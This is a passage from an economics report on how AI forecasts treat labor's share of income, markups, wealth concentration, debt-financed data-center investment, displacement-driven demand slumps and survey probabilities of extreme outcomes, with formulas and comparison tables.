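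These choices can change how we explain the long decline in labor's share. In 2015 the economist Matthew Rognlie subtracted depreciation, separated housing from other industries, and found that the rise in capital's share since 1948 came entirely from housing. Outside housing, capital's share fell until the 1970s and then recovered. He thought changes in markups, or how far firms set prices above costs, explained this better than a build-up of machines did. Korinek and colleagues assume competitive markets, so higher markups can't reduce labor's share in their model.

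Depreciation doesn't account for the fall in labor's share in their extreme scenario, though. They assume that capital wears out by 5 percent a year. With that depreciation subtracted from income, labor's share still falls from 73 to 57 percent, compared with 60 to 45 percent without the subtraction.

Headlines about record lows are also a poor way to follow the trend. In January, Fortune (2026) reported 53.8 percent as the lowest share since 1947. In June, Scheid reported 54.1 percent as the lowest. Both can be right only if the bureau revised its data between the two reports or the figures cover different parts of the economy.

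Scheid attributes the recent fall in labor's share partly to AI. The FRED figures imply that the share fell by about 0.8 points in the year to the third quarter of 2026. With their mid-2026 values, Korinek and colleagues' equation gives a total AI effect since 2024 of 0.2 points in the modest scenario and 0.7 in the extreme one. Their data on AI use are conservative, but AI probably explains only part of the latest fall, and it can't explain the decline in earlier decades.

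### Which kind of omission?

| Model | What happens to labor's share | Kind of omission |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's productivity formula, and forecasts that use it | It is a fixed weight in the calculation | Absent |
| Cobb-Douglas with fixed exponents, as in FRB/US's main sector | It can't change | Switched off |
| Korinek and colleagues' 2026 scenarios | It falls to 45 percent in the extreme case | A fall to near zero is switched off |
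| Korinek and Suh; Restrepo | It can fall to zero | None, but the productivity forecasts don't use these models |

The 2026 scenarios rule out a fall in labor's share to near zero because they limit AI to cognitive work. If AI did all of that work alone, with the extreme scenario's cost savings and unlimited capital, the share would still be about 35 percent.

The resemblance to 2008 is therefore weaker for labor's share than for explosive growth. Before the crisis, central banks' forecasts didn't show what would happen if lenders failed, whereas Korinek and colleagues report the fall in labor's share from 60 to 45 percent in their abstract, and anyone can change their model's inputs. The model's main weakness on this question is its assumption about the number of new tasks, which could move the 2030 result by 20 points.

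A productivity forecast that holds labor's share fixed can still be roughly right about productivity. But it isn't a reliable guide to how workers will fare, because the same TFP gain can raise or lower their pay, depending on how fast the economy adds capital and how much work shifts to machines.

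## Do they leave out concentration of markets and wealth?

When labor's share of income falls, more goes to the owners of machines and software. Who gains from AI therefore depends on two kinds of concentration. A market is concentrated when a few firms supply it and can charge more than their costs, and wealth is concentrated when a few people own most of the capital. Either can happen without the other. If three companies sold all AI services at twice their cost, but every household owned an equal stake in them, profits would be high and wealth evenly spread. If hundreds of AI companies competed fiercely and one family owned them all, AI would be cheap, but that family would receive the income from AI capital.

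### Competitive markets and missing owners

In the 2026 scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, every task sells for what it costs to produce, and wages and the rent on capital account for all output. AI developers therefore earn only the market return on their computers. All workers in an occupational group are identical, and the model does not describe the owners of capital. The owners' income rises by 81 percent in the extreme scenario, but the model can't show whether that money goes to millions of pension savers or a few thousand families.

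Economists who study how to share the gains from AI also leave out some of this. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys proposals such as a universal basic income and taxes on computing power, but does not specify markups. It argues that its results hold if the income of each input roughly follows what that input contributes to output. That assumption is reasonable for comparing taxes, but the paper also expects AI to be a winner-takes-most market, where it is least likely to hold.

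The contract review in the earlier example costs $100 without AI and $64 with it. Suppose law firms compete and pass all their savings on to clients, while a single AI developer charges a markup of 50 percent over its costs.

| How the review is done | Cost with AI | Client saves, no markup | Client saves, 50% markup | Developer's extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer works with AI ($60 of time, $4 of AI) | $64 | $36 | $34 | $2 |
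| AI works alone | $64 | $36 | $4 | $32 |
| AI works alone, with the extreme scenario's saving | $45 | $55 | $33 | $22 |

The markup hardly matters while AI assists a lawyer, because the client mostly pays for the lawyer's time, but it applies to the whole bill once AI works alone. Assuming competitive pricing is therefore fairly harmless in the modest scenario but a strong assumption in the extreme one, where AI mostly works alone. There, AI takes over $16.20 worth of workers' tasks in the 100-dollar economy and does them at a cost of about $7.30. If customers bought the same amount, a 50 percent markup would turn about $3.60 of the $8.90 saving into profit.

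Workers lose from a markup because they are also customers. In the model, if the return on capital stays the same, the whole productivity gain goes to wages, but profits from a markup would leave less of that gain for workers. A user could imitate a markup by entering a smaller cost saving, but the model would then count the difference as an extra cost, even though it would go to the developer's shareholders.

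### How a monopolist could price AI

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, show how a higher price for AI can hurt the workers AI displaces. Under standard assumptions, a higher price helps these workers because some firms go back to hiring them. In the paper's model, a country buys AI from a foreign monopolist, which charges firms for access and for each use. Firms in one sector either adopt AI and dismiss all their less-skilled workers or don't adopt it at all. The displaced workers crowd into the rest of the economy, and their wages fall.

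If the monopolist then raises its price, customers pay more, but firms don't rehire anyone as long as AI remains cheaper than the old method. Displaced workers can therefore lose twice, once when cheap AI arrives and again when it becomes expensive, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm".

The monopolist can raise its fees until a firm would do better by going back to workers. That limit is

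$$\left(\frac{c_{AI}}{c_{old}}\right)^{\sigma-1} \le \frac{F}{F+\phi}$$

where the c's are the costs of producing one unit with AI and with the old method, F is the firm's other fixed cost, φ is the access fee, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between different firms' products.

Suppose a unit cost $100 before AI and costs $64 with it. Displaced workers now accept lower wages, so the old method would cost $90. If σ is 4, the left side is (64/90)³, or 0.36, and the monopolist can charge an access fee of up to 1.8 times the firm's other fixed cost. At that maximum, if customers spend the same total amount, the sector can support only 36 percent as many firms. Customers pay less for each product but have far fewer to choose from, and under the formulas their net benefit is equivalent to a fall in costs from $100 to $90. The monopolist captures the rest of the saving, and customers keep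 that $10 only because displaced workers earn less.

The model shows what could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Its assumption of a foreign monopolist fits Portugal better than the United States, although Athey and Scott Morton think it also roughly fits a country whose AI profits reach few of its people. They acknowledge that freely available models could limit a monopolist's power, and that monopoly profits may be the main reward for developing better AI.

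Lehr and Restrepo (2025) consider the same decision from the seller's side. They find that an AI company that cares about people's welfare as well as its profits should price closer to its costs, because the efficiency gains outweigh the harm to some workers. A company that mainly wants to avoid disrupting the labor market should at first charge even more than a profit-maximizing one. This second result depends on a high price slowing job losses. A high price can do that while firms are still deciding whether to adopt AI, but in Athey and Scott Morton's model it no longer can once they have all switched.

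### How automation concentrates wealth

Automation can also concentrate wealth without any markups. In textbook growth models, one representative household owns all the capital and saves until the return equals a fixed number that reflects its patience, so automation can't change the long-run return. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) replaces this household with many, each of which builds up a fortune until a random event, such as a death without an inheritance, wipes it out. Automation makes firms want more capital, and households hold more only if the return is higher. The return therefore stays higher in the long run, and fortunes grow faster before they disappear.

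In the simplest version, the share of households with more than x times the wealth they started with, among people with the same wage and counting the value of future wages, is

$$\Pr(\text{wealth} > x) = x^{-1/\alpha}$$

where α is capital's share of income after depreciation. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, that share rises from 27 to 43 percent. If it stayed there, the proportion of households with more than ten times their starting wealth would rise from about one in 5,000 to one in 200. The change would take decades, so a forecast that ends in 2030 would miss most of it even if the model included it.

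This simple version understates the inequality of real economies, so Moll and colleagues add risky investments and then simulate the automation of routine jobs since 1980. Wages fall at the bottom and middle of the distribution while capital income rises at the top. In the model, automation raises the ratio of 99.9th-percentile income to 99th-percentile income from about 3.5 to about 4.5. The increase in top-end inequality is about three-quarters of what economists have measured in US data.

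That is probably an upper estimate of automation's contribution, because they set the amount of automation to reproduce the entire fall in labor's share of income. If housing or higher markups caused some of the fall, as Matthew Rognlie's work suggests, automation explains less. But the return on investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points after 1980, as the theory predicts, even though interest rates on safe government debt fell.

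Korinek and colleagues took the shape of their capital supply curve from this model but left out the households that produce it. This omission may matter little for a GDP forecast. Moll and colleagues write that in their model "macro matters for inequality, but inequality does not matter for macro", so who owns the capital has no effect on output. They note that economists who model household finances more realistically often find that ownership does affect output.

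### A simulation with both kinds of concentration

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* combines a markup on AI with unequal ownership. The AI developer takes a quarter of the value that cognitive work adds, or about an eighth of all output. That share rises to a quarter of output if the developer's pricing power grows with automation, and to nearly half if AI businesses also displace other firms. Without the markup, competition eliminates any lasting surplus.

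The markup also changes who owns the country's capital. If the developer is foreign and reinvests all its profits in the country, it ends up owning about 70 percent of that capital. If it takes all the profits home as goods, it owns none, but the country invests less and its output falls to about three-quarters of what it would otherwise be.

The simulation gives a Gini coefficient for household wealth of about 0.63, on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The richest 1 percent own about 24 percent of the wealth. These figures depend on how much returns vary between households, and the simulation's starting values for that come from existing data, so the figures are not a forecast. If the standard deviation of returns were 3 percentage points instead of 5, the richest 1 percent would own 12 percent, and at 7 points they would own 39 percent.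 Growiec and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.75 for US wealth today and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares, so the simulated economy is less unequal than the US already is.

The eighth of output is also an assumption. The paper acknowledges that the leading AI companies still lose money, and says their investors are betting on the markup.

### What the AI market looks like now

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, treat the US AI sector as if it were an island that buys electricity and labor from the mainland and sells it AI services. They estimate that the island's GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of the US total. To get this figure, they add $110 billion of computing for research and training to $164 billion of AI services, then subtract $23 billion for power and labor.

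For this estimate, Korinek and McKelvey assumed from limited data on companies' margins that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing they use. After paying engineers, AI companies keep about $44 billion of that markup, or around 0.15 percent of US output. That is far below the eighth of output in the simulation, and well below what the same companies spent on computing to develop their models. The 2025 figures therefore show no sign of lasting excess profit.

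Prices have also fallen quickly, with AI output of a given quality getting about 94 percent cheaper every year by Korinek and McKelvey's measure. Their estimate doesn't show that competition is squeezing margins, because costs have fallen too and they assume that margins stay constant. They also expect that the decline could slow or reverse once AI can replace workers, because buyers would then compare its price with a person's wage instead of with the price of last year's AI. A monopolist in Athey and Scott Morton's model also sets its price against wages.

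There is also direct evidence of competition. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales of language models through Microsoft's cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies. They found that new suppliers kept entering, the leading models changed often, and no model dominated every use. Open-source models, which other companies can run and sell, cost about 90 percent less than closed models of similar ability.

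Even so, most buyers have stayed with the expensive models. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a post by the blogger whoisnnamdi, cites the study's finding that open-source models consistently handled less than 30 percent of the text. Most firms also concentrate their use on one model. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) concluded from earlier OpenRouter data that the differences between models give their makers some power over prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), a seminar summary from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, adds that the average price buyers paid stayed roughly flat, which suggests they spent the savings on better models.

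Estimates of demand also imply that sellers could charge much more if they had no rivals. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent price cut raises use by only slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. A monopolist facing a demand elasticity of ε would charge ε/(ε − 1) times its cost, which is 11 times at an elasticity of 1.1. The estimate is preliminary, and buyers can switch more easily over time, but markups near 1.5 mean that something is holding prices down.

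If competition is keeping AI prices low, they could stay low, but companies may instead be using low prices to grow. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, the way companies charge for AI suggests that they are putting adoption ahead of short-term profits. *Concentrating Intelligence*, a study of the language-model market, describes fierce competition among the leaders but also economies of scale that could concentrate the market later. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports estimates that the five largest data-center companies will raise their capital spending from about $380 billion in 2025 to $1.09 trillion in 2027. Few new entrants could match that spending, though a smaller company can still run an open-source model on rented computers.

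AI may also concentrate the industries that use it. In the model in Firooz, Leduc and Liu's *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (2026), large firms adopt AI first because they can spread its fixed cost over more sales, so they gain market share. As AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it and win customers back. Concentration in the model peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI, and about 18 percent of US firms now use it.

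The data partly fit this. Between 2010 and 2018, the top firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more in industries where AI hiring grew one standard deviation faster. Between 2019 and 2025 that link disappeared. But 18 percent is too close to an estimated peak of 15 percent to show that concentration will now fall. In both periods, markups grew faster in industries with more AI hiring. Firooz and colleagues expect them to keep rising if adoption grows because AI gets cheaper and better. A less concentrated industry could therefore still pass on less of its savings.

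### How easily could forecasters add it?

The 2026 scenarios switch off markups by assuming that prices equal costs, which sets the markup to zero. Restoring a fixed markup would take one more number and a line for profits. The scenarios leave out what determines the markup, such as rivals, fees and the threat of open-source models. So do the forecasts that use Acemoglu's productivity formula, which contains neither prices nor owners.

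Wealth concentration is a clearer case of forecasters not using a model that already exists. Moll and colleagues published one in 2022 and fitted it to US data, and Korinek and colleagues already use part of it. Central banks' output forecasts were worse in 2008 because they left out the financial accelerator, but a GDP forecast for 2030 probably loses little accuracy by leaving out who owns the machines. The omission matters more to a finance ministry that must decide whether to tax wages, AI companies' profits or large fortunes in the 2040s.

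## Do they leave out finance and falling demand?

The most detailed AI scenarios leave out financial crises and slumps in demand, which would be the closest repeat of what economists missed in 2008. Korinek and colleagues omit business cycles and financial market disruption, though they write that these could matter in any of their three scenarios, including the modest one. They also leave out how layoffs can cut spending and so cause more layoffs. In their extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030, yet firms sell everything they produce.

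At a European Central Bank forum in mid-2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, described two opposite ways AI could cause economic trouble, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *AI究竟是福是祸* (2026). The money already spent on AI may not earn the expected return, in which case investment and share prices would fall and lenders would lose money (an AI bust). Or AI may succeed so fast that it replaces many workers, who then spend less and may stop paying their mortgages (a displacement slump).

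An AI bust could happen even if AI is useful. The economist Jared Bernstein, talking to Paul Krugman in Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), called AI "probably a bubble" but also expected it to raise productivity significantly. Both can be true if competition keeps AI prices low, so customers get most of the benefit and the companies that borrowed to supply AI struggle to repay their debts.

### How big is the boom, and who pays for it?

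US spending on data centers and the equipment inside them is about $840 billion a year, or 2½ percent of GDP, according to Jason Furman (2026) in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. That is already a larger share of GDP than in the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. That would be a larger share of the economy than the American booms in canals, railroads, electrification and highways. The projection assumes that by 2032 companies will have finished data centers with a capacity of 183 gigawatts, at about $41 billion per gigawatt, and started on many more. Companies can cancel plans, so the total could be much smaller.

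Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the cash their businesses generate for the first time. Other investors would have to supply the rest through bonds, leases, private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) and special-purpose vehicles (separate companies that own a project and borrow against it).

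A Meta data center in Louisiana is an example. According to 董, in *AI崩盘终极推演*, a Chinese account of research by the forecasting firm TS Lombard, the project costs $30 billion. Meta sold 80 percent of it to an investment company, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion. Meta promised to rent the center for 20 years but divided this into five four-year leases, so only a small part of the debt appears on its balance sheet.

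If debt covers $27 billion of the $30 billion, the owners have the same 10 percent stake as the family that bought a $300,000 house with a $270,000 loan. A 10 percent fall in the value of the building and its equipment would wipe it out. Meta's promise makes the loan much safer than a mortgage for as long as Meta can pay. But computing equipment accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI data center, and it goes out of date far faster than a house.

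In *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) call such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the obligations are like debt but mostly don't appear in the technology companies' accounts. Banks provide funding lines to the vehicles, so trouble there could spread to the banks. According to Columbia Business School, pension funds and property trusts also hold claims on the data centers, and some firms are exploring leasing out AI chips and selling securities backed by them. TS Lombard estimates the AI industry's hidden obligations at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

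### What if AI disappoints?

Furman used FRB/US, the model behind the Fed's June 2005 exercise on house prices, to estimate how much the AI boom has added to the US economy. Spending on data centers and their equipment is above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. He assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending goes to imports, so it adds only about 0.3 percent of GDP to American output. Higher share prices have also encouraged households to spend, and he estimates that the two effects together have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent.

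If the boom ended and the AI share gains disappeared, growth in the model would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point the year after. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession", but he stresses that this is just one model and asks whether its prediction is right.

In the simulation, investment and share prices fall, but lenders don't lose money. The 2005 exercise left out lenders' losses too, which made its results mild, and its figures looked accurate until Lehman Brothers failed. The model is also nearly symmetric, so a bust looks like the boom in reverse. In reality, debt makes the effects of gains and losses unequal. A borrower whose assets gain 10 percent can borrow slightly more cheaply, but if they lose 10 percent and it has little money of its own, it may not be able to borrow at all.

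Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group, reached a similar figure with simple arithmetic in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* US shares cost about 40 times companies' annual earnings. If the ratio fell to 30, slightly above its average from 1989 to 2019, households would lose about $10 trillion of the $40 trillion they hold in shares. People typically cut spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so spending would fall by about $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. He thinks this would slow growth substantially but probably would not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession.

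Bivens gives two reasons why the housing crash was worse. The first is that it reduced spending more. Relative to the economy, the loss of wealth from 2006 to 2009 was about twice as large, and half of it was in housing. People cut their spending two or three times as much for a dollar lost on a house as for a dollar lost on shares. The table applies his figures to an economy of today's size.

| | Wealth lost | Spending cut per dollar lost | Total spending cut |
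|---|---|---|---|
| AI bust, shares | $10 trillion | 2 cents | $200 billion |
| Crash like 2006–2009, shares | $10 trillion | 2 cents | $200 billion |
| Crash like 2006–2009, houses | $10 trillion | 4 to 6 cents | $400–600 billion |

By this estimate, a repeat of the housing crash would cut spending by 2 to 2.6 percent of GDP, three or four times as much as an AI bust would.

His second reason is debt. Internet companies had raised most of their money by selling shares, so when they failed after 2000, shareholders lost money but few lenders did. In 2008 the losses fell on people and firms that owed money, so one default caused others. Bivens found that AI companies were still paying for most of their investment from profits, but his data end in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for 2026 weaken the argument considerably. Bivens had also warned that the financial sector is good at hiding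 risks from the kind of data he used.

He adds that the long slump of the 2010s came from cuts in government spending, not the financial crisis itself. The New York Fed's model with financial frictions is evidence against this, since it forecast a very slow recovery in December 2008, before those cuts.

The loss of share wealth could also be larger than Bivens assumed. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, an Atlanta Fed study, Mitra and Rapach (2026) consider falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500 and project substantial declines in consumption. With Bivens's numbers, a 50 percent fall would cut spending by $400 billion, or 1.3 percent of GDP.

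TS Lombard's scenario does include losses for lenders. Its chief macro strategist, Dario Perkins, thinks the boom will probably end in early 2028, and that a slowdown in AI investment could be enough to end it. One company's investment is another's revenue, so suppliers' sales stop growing as soon as investment does. The S&P 500 then falls by 30 percent, lenders lose $125 billion to $190 billion, and US GDP falls by about 2 percentage points. Perkins calls this a mild recession and not another 2008, because households and most firms are in good financial shape and the Fed has room to cut interest rates. Oxford Economics, another forecasting firm, expects a "deep and painful" recession, according to Pringle (2026), in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*.

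The two previous busts suggest that forecasters can make large errors even when banks survive. CEPR, a research group in Washington, compared the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts with what happened.

| | Growth forecast for the next three years | Actual growth | Total shortfall | Jobs below forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | 2.4%, 3.4%, 3.3% | 1.0%, 1.7%, 2.8% | 3.6 points | 6.6 million |
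| January 2008 | 1.7%, 2.8%, 3.5% | 0.1%, -2.6%, 2.7% | 7.8 points | more than 12 million |

The 2001 shortfall was almost half as large as the one after 2008, even though lenders did not collapse. The technology crash was not the only thing that went wrong in those years, however. CEPR also notes that hardly anyone knew before 2008 that the insurer AIG had guaranteed hundreds of billions of dollars of mortgage securities. An estimate of lenders' losses from an AI bust can include only the debts that forecasters know about.

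### What if AI succeeds quickly?

In February 2026 the research firm CitriniResearch published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, a widely read story about a displacement slump. It is written as a memo dated June 2028, and the firm calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In March, Meng and Chen (2026) put a similar sequence into equations in an early version of *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* They call it a stress test, meaning a calculation of how bad things could get under harsh assumptions.

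In their model, firms replace workers with AI, so total pay falls and people spend less. Lower sales reduce profits, which pushes firms to replace more workers. Output keeps rising, but more of the income goes to owners of capital, who spend less of each dollar than workers do. AI assistants also compare prices and negotiate for customers, which cuts the earnings of businesses that profit when customers don't shop around, such as travel agents and some software companies.

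The size of the fall in demand depends on how much people spend from capital income. Meng and Chen assume that people spend 85 cents of each dollar of pay and 15 cents of each dollar of capital income. In the 100-dollar economy, where workers earn $60, consumers spend $57. If labor's share falls to 45 percent, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, and output doesn't change, consumers spend $46.50, or 18 percent less. Meng and Chen acknowledge that studies' estimates of spending from capital income range from 30 to 40 cents per dollar. At 35 cents, the same fall in labor's share reduces spending by 12 percent.

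Output would have to rise by 23 percent to make up for the larger fall, and in the extreme scenario it rises by 32 percent, so consumers would spend about $61, more than at the start. A falling labor share does not cause a slump on its own. But firms would have to invest the other $71 of output, compared with $43 before, or leave it unsold. The model of Korinek and colleagues assumes that they always invest it. Whether they would depends on investors' confidence and lenders' willingness to finance them, and the model includes neither.

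Meng and Chen link lost income to lenders with a formula for the chance that a borrower defaults:

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\ln r}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here r is the borrower's income divided by the debt payments due, σ measures how much income fluctuates (they use 0.2), and Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. Their example is a borrower with a good credit record whose income is 1.5 times the payments. The right-hand column applies the formula to a borrower with income 2.5 times the payments.

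| Permanent loss of income | Default risk, income 1.5 times payments | Default risk, income 2.5 times payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | almost zero |
| 10% | 6.7% | almost zero |
| 20% | 18.1% | less than 0.1% |
| 30% | 40.3% | 0.3% |

The risk in their example rises faster and faster as income falls. But a borrower whose income is only 1.5 times the payments spends two-thirds of it on debt, which is unusual for someone with good credit. Most such borrowers are closer to the right-hand column, although the formula understates their risk by leaving out food and taxes. It also leaves out savings and the option of selling the house, which lower the risk.

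Even so, the example shows a weakness in how lenders judge risk. Before 2008, lenders often lent to people who were unlikely to repay. In a displacement slump, the loans would be sound when the bank made them, and the borrowers would lose their jobs afterward. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, but Meng and Chen note that defaults would become a national crisis only if the lost income were permanent, many borrowers lost it at once, and they could not renegotiate their loans. House prices fell by 40 percent in Detroit when its car industry collapsed and by 30 percent in Houston after the energy bust of the 1980s, but severe local losses like these need not spread to the rest of the country.

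In the stress test's rapid scenario, consumption falls by 5 to 12 percent if the government does nothing. Meng and Chen compare this with the 5 percent fall in the recession of 2007 to 2009. But their figure is the total over ten years, while the earlier fall took a year and a half, so governments would have much more time to respond. In their simulations, prompt, large payments to households can stabilize the economy, while small payments that arrive after two years do much less.

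They also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly chosen parameter values. In the typical run new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14 percent of runs demand fell short by more than 30 percent. That share depends on the ranges from which they drew the values, so it is not the probability of a crisis. A crisis occurs in the model only when adoption is fast, feedback from falling demand is strong, and spending is concentrated among high earners.

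The last of these conditions is less alarming than it sounds. The richest fifth of households account for around 59 percent of US consumer spending, and Meng and Chen estimate that a 10 percent cut in their incomes would reduce total consumption by about 5 to 6 percent. Their estimate assumes that these households would cut spending in proportion to their lost income, but many have savings. They also own most shares, which would probably rise if AI succeeded. Meng and Chen acknowledge that cheaper goods could also offset some of the lost pay.

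The evidence that the process has started is weak. Meng and Chen compared 22 groups of occupations and found that wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those most exposed to AI. But wages in the same occupations had already lagged between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI was in use, and the additional slowdown was too small to distinguish from chance. They found no clear link between AI exposure and employment.

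The absence of visible job losses doesn't prove much either. According to the abstract of the paper's December 2026 version, under its assumptions the main employment estimates could not rule out that employers had turned all the time AI saves into job cuts.

Fornaro and Wolf have a more conventional model of falling demand. In their model, AI weakens demand, which lowers the interest rate needed to keep people employed, possibly to below zero. The central bank can't cut its rate much below zero, so it may be unable to prevent a slump. They recommend employment subsidies and lower taxes on labor. Economists can already model AI's effect on demand, but the growth forecasts leave this effect out, much as central banks before 2008 left out the financial accelerator.

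### Who models these links, and who only describes them?

Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed by the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's business school on November 30, 2026 named a collapse in AI-related spending as the likely cause of the next recession. Their most common answer for when it would start was 2029 or later. The panel is small, with 47 responses in the June round published by the Kent Clark Center (2026). Menzie Chinn, who writes Econbrowser, observes that a collapse in AI spending is hard to separate from a stock market crash, since technology companies make up between a third and half of the S&P 500. He also thinks financing could suffer larger shocks than current baseline forecasts include.

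Official bodies have become more worried during 2026. In January, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) described the risks to the economy and the financial system as moderate, but noted that share prices had run far ahead of what debt markets implied. By late June, the BIS was warning that a reversal in AI spending could push some economies into recession. At the European Central Bank's forum, Tobias Adrian of the IMF said he worried most about borrowers and investors both taking on debt, because losses would then hit twice. According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026), the IMF has also published scenarios that treat AI as a change in the financial system as well as in technology.

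Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England described a different danger at the forum. AI models can find security flaws in companies' software, and criminals can study the repairs to attack firms that are slow to install them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) warns that AI agents may trade in ways people can't understand or anticipate. He wants stress tests of the financial system to include such a market, but doesn't estimate what the danger could cost.

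| | AI bust | Displacement slump |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | Left out | Job losses modeled, but not falling demand or defaults |
| Furman, with the Fed's FRB/US | Falls in investment and share prices modeled, but not lenders' losses | Left out |
| Atlanta Fed | Lost share wealth modeled | Outside the study's subject |
| TS Lombard | Lenders' losses and GDP estimated | Outside the scenario's subject |
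| Meng and Chen | Outside the stress test's subject | Falling demand modeled, with a separate formula for defaults |
| Fornaro and Wolf | Outside the model's subject | Weak demand and the limit on interest rates modeled |
| BIS and IMF | Warnings about debt and a reversal in spending | Not part of those warnings |

Furman's simulation deliberately leaves out any productivity gain from AI, while Korinek and colleagues leave out demand. An official could use neither to estimate what a displacement slump would do to jobs and banks. Adding the two results together would not help, because the slump comes from the interaction between productivity gains and demand.

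Leaving out an AI bust also affects the scenarios' results for 2030. TS Lombard's fall of 2 percentage points in GDP is larger than the 1.6 percent gain in the modest scenario, although the economy could recover part of it by then. The high-growth scenarios also depend on finance, because they assume that investors will readily pay for much more computing equipment, and lenders might refuse after a bust. Anyone using the model can simulate scarce credit by making capital respond less to higher returns, which removes about a third of the GDP gain in the extreme scenario. But the model can't show what would make credit scarce, or how much AI investment would put lenders at risk.

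## How much weight do forecasters give to the extreme outcomes?

Economists have published models of explosive growth, of a labor share that falls to zero and of a slump that follows mass layoffs. These models change a forecast only if the forecaster gives the outcome some probability. The best evidence on those probabilities comes from a survey run from October 2025 to February 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events.

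### What the survey found

The survey covered 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. They forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, then repeated the forecasts under three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030. The exercise took about eight hours on average.

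In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and completes years of research in months or days. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely firms use it.

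On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent, and the public gave it 18 percent. The table shows the median economist's forecasts.

| | Recent level | 2030 | 2030, rapid AI | 2050 | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
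| Annual TFP growth, five-year average | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labor share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth owned by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects the economy of the late 2040s to grow no faster than it did in the 1990s. People from AI companies and policy groups expect 5.3 percent growth in that case, and no group's median is near 30 percent. The forecast changes in jobs and wealth are larger, with about 10 million fewer people in the labor force because of AI and the richest tenth owning a share of wealth last seen in 1939.

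Economists most often attributed their modest growth forecasts to slow adoption, since electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

### Where the extreme outcomes drop out

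The median economist expected growth of 2.0 percent with slow AI progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 2.5 percent, in line with the headline forecast. Doubling the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 28 percent, and lowering the chance of slow progress to match, raises the forecast only to 2.6 percent. If economists kept the chance of rapid progress at 14 percent but expected growth of 10 percent in that scenario, the forecast would be 3.4 percent.

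The low weight on extreme growth therefore comes mostly from what economists expect highly capable AI to do to the economy. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP growth averages about 8 percent a year from 2025 to 2029. Even if AI progressed rapidly, the median economist gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would exceed 5.5 percent over those years. Multiplying that by the one-in-seven chance of rapid progress gives the extreme scenario a probability of roughly 1 percent or less.

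The institute also measured this by splitting the total variance (the spread of all the economists' forecasts, including the range each gave) into four parts. The table shows the results for growth to 2030.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy, for a given level of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about the economy, for a given level of AI progress | 16.1% |
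| Each economist's uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% |
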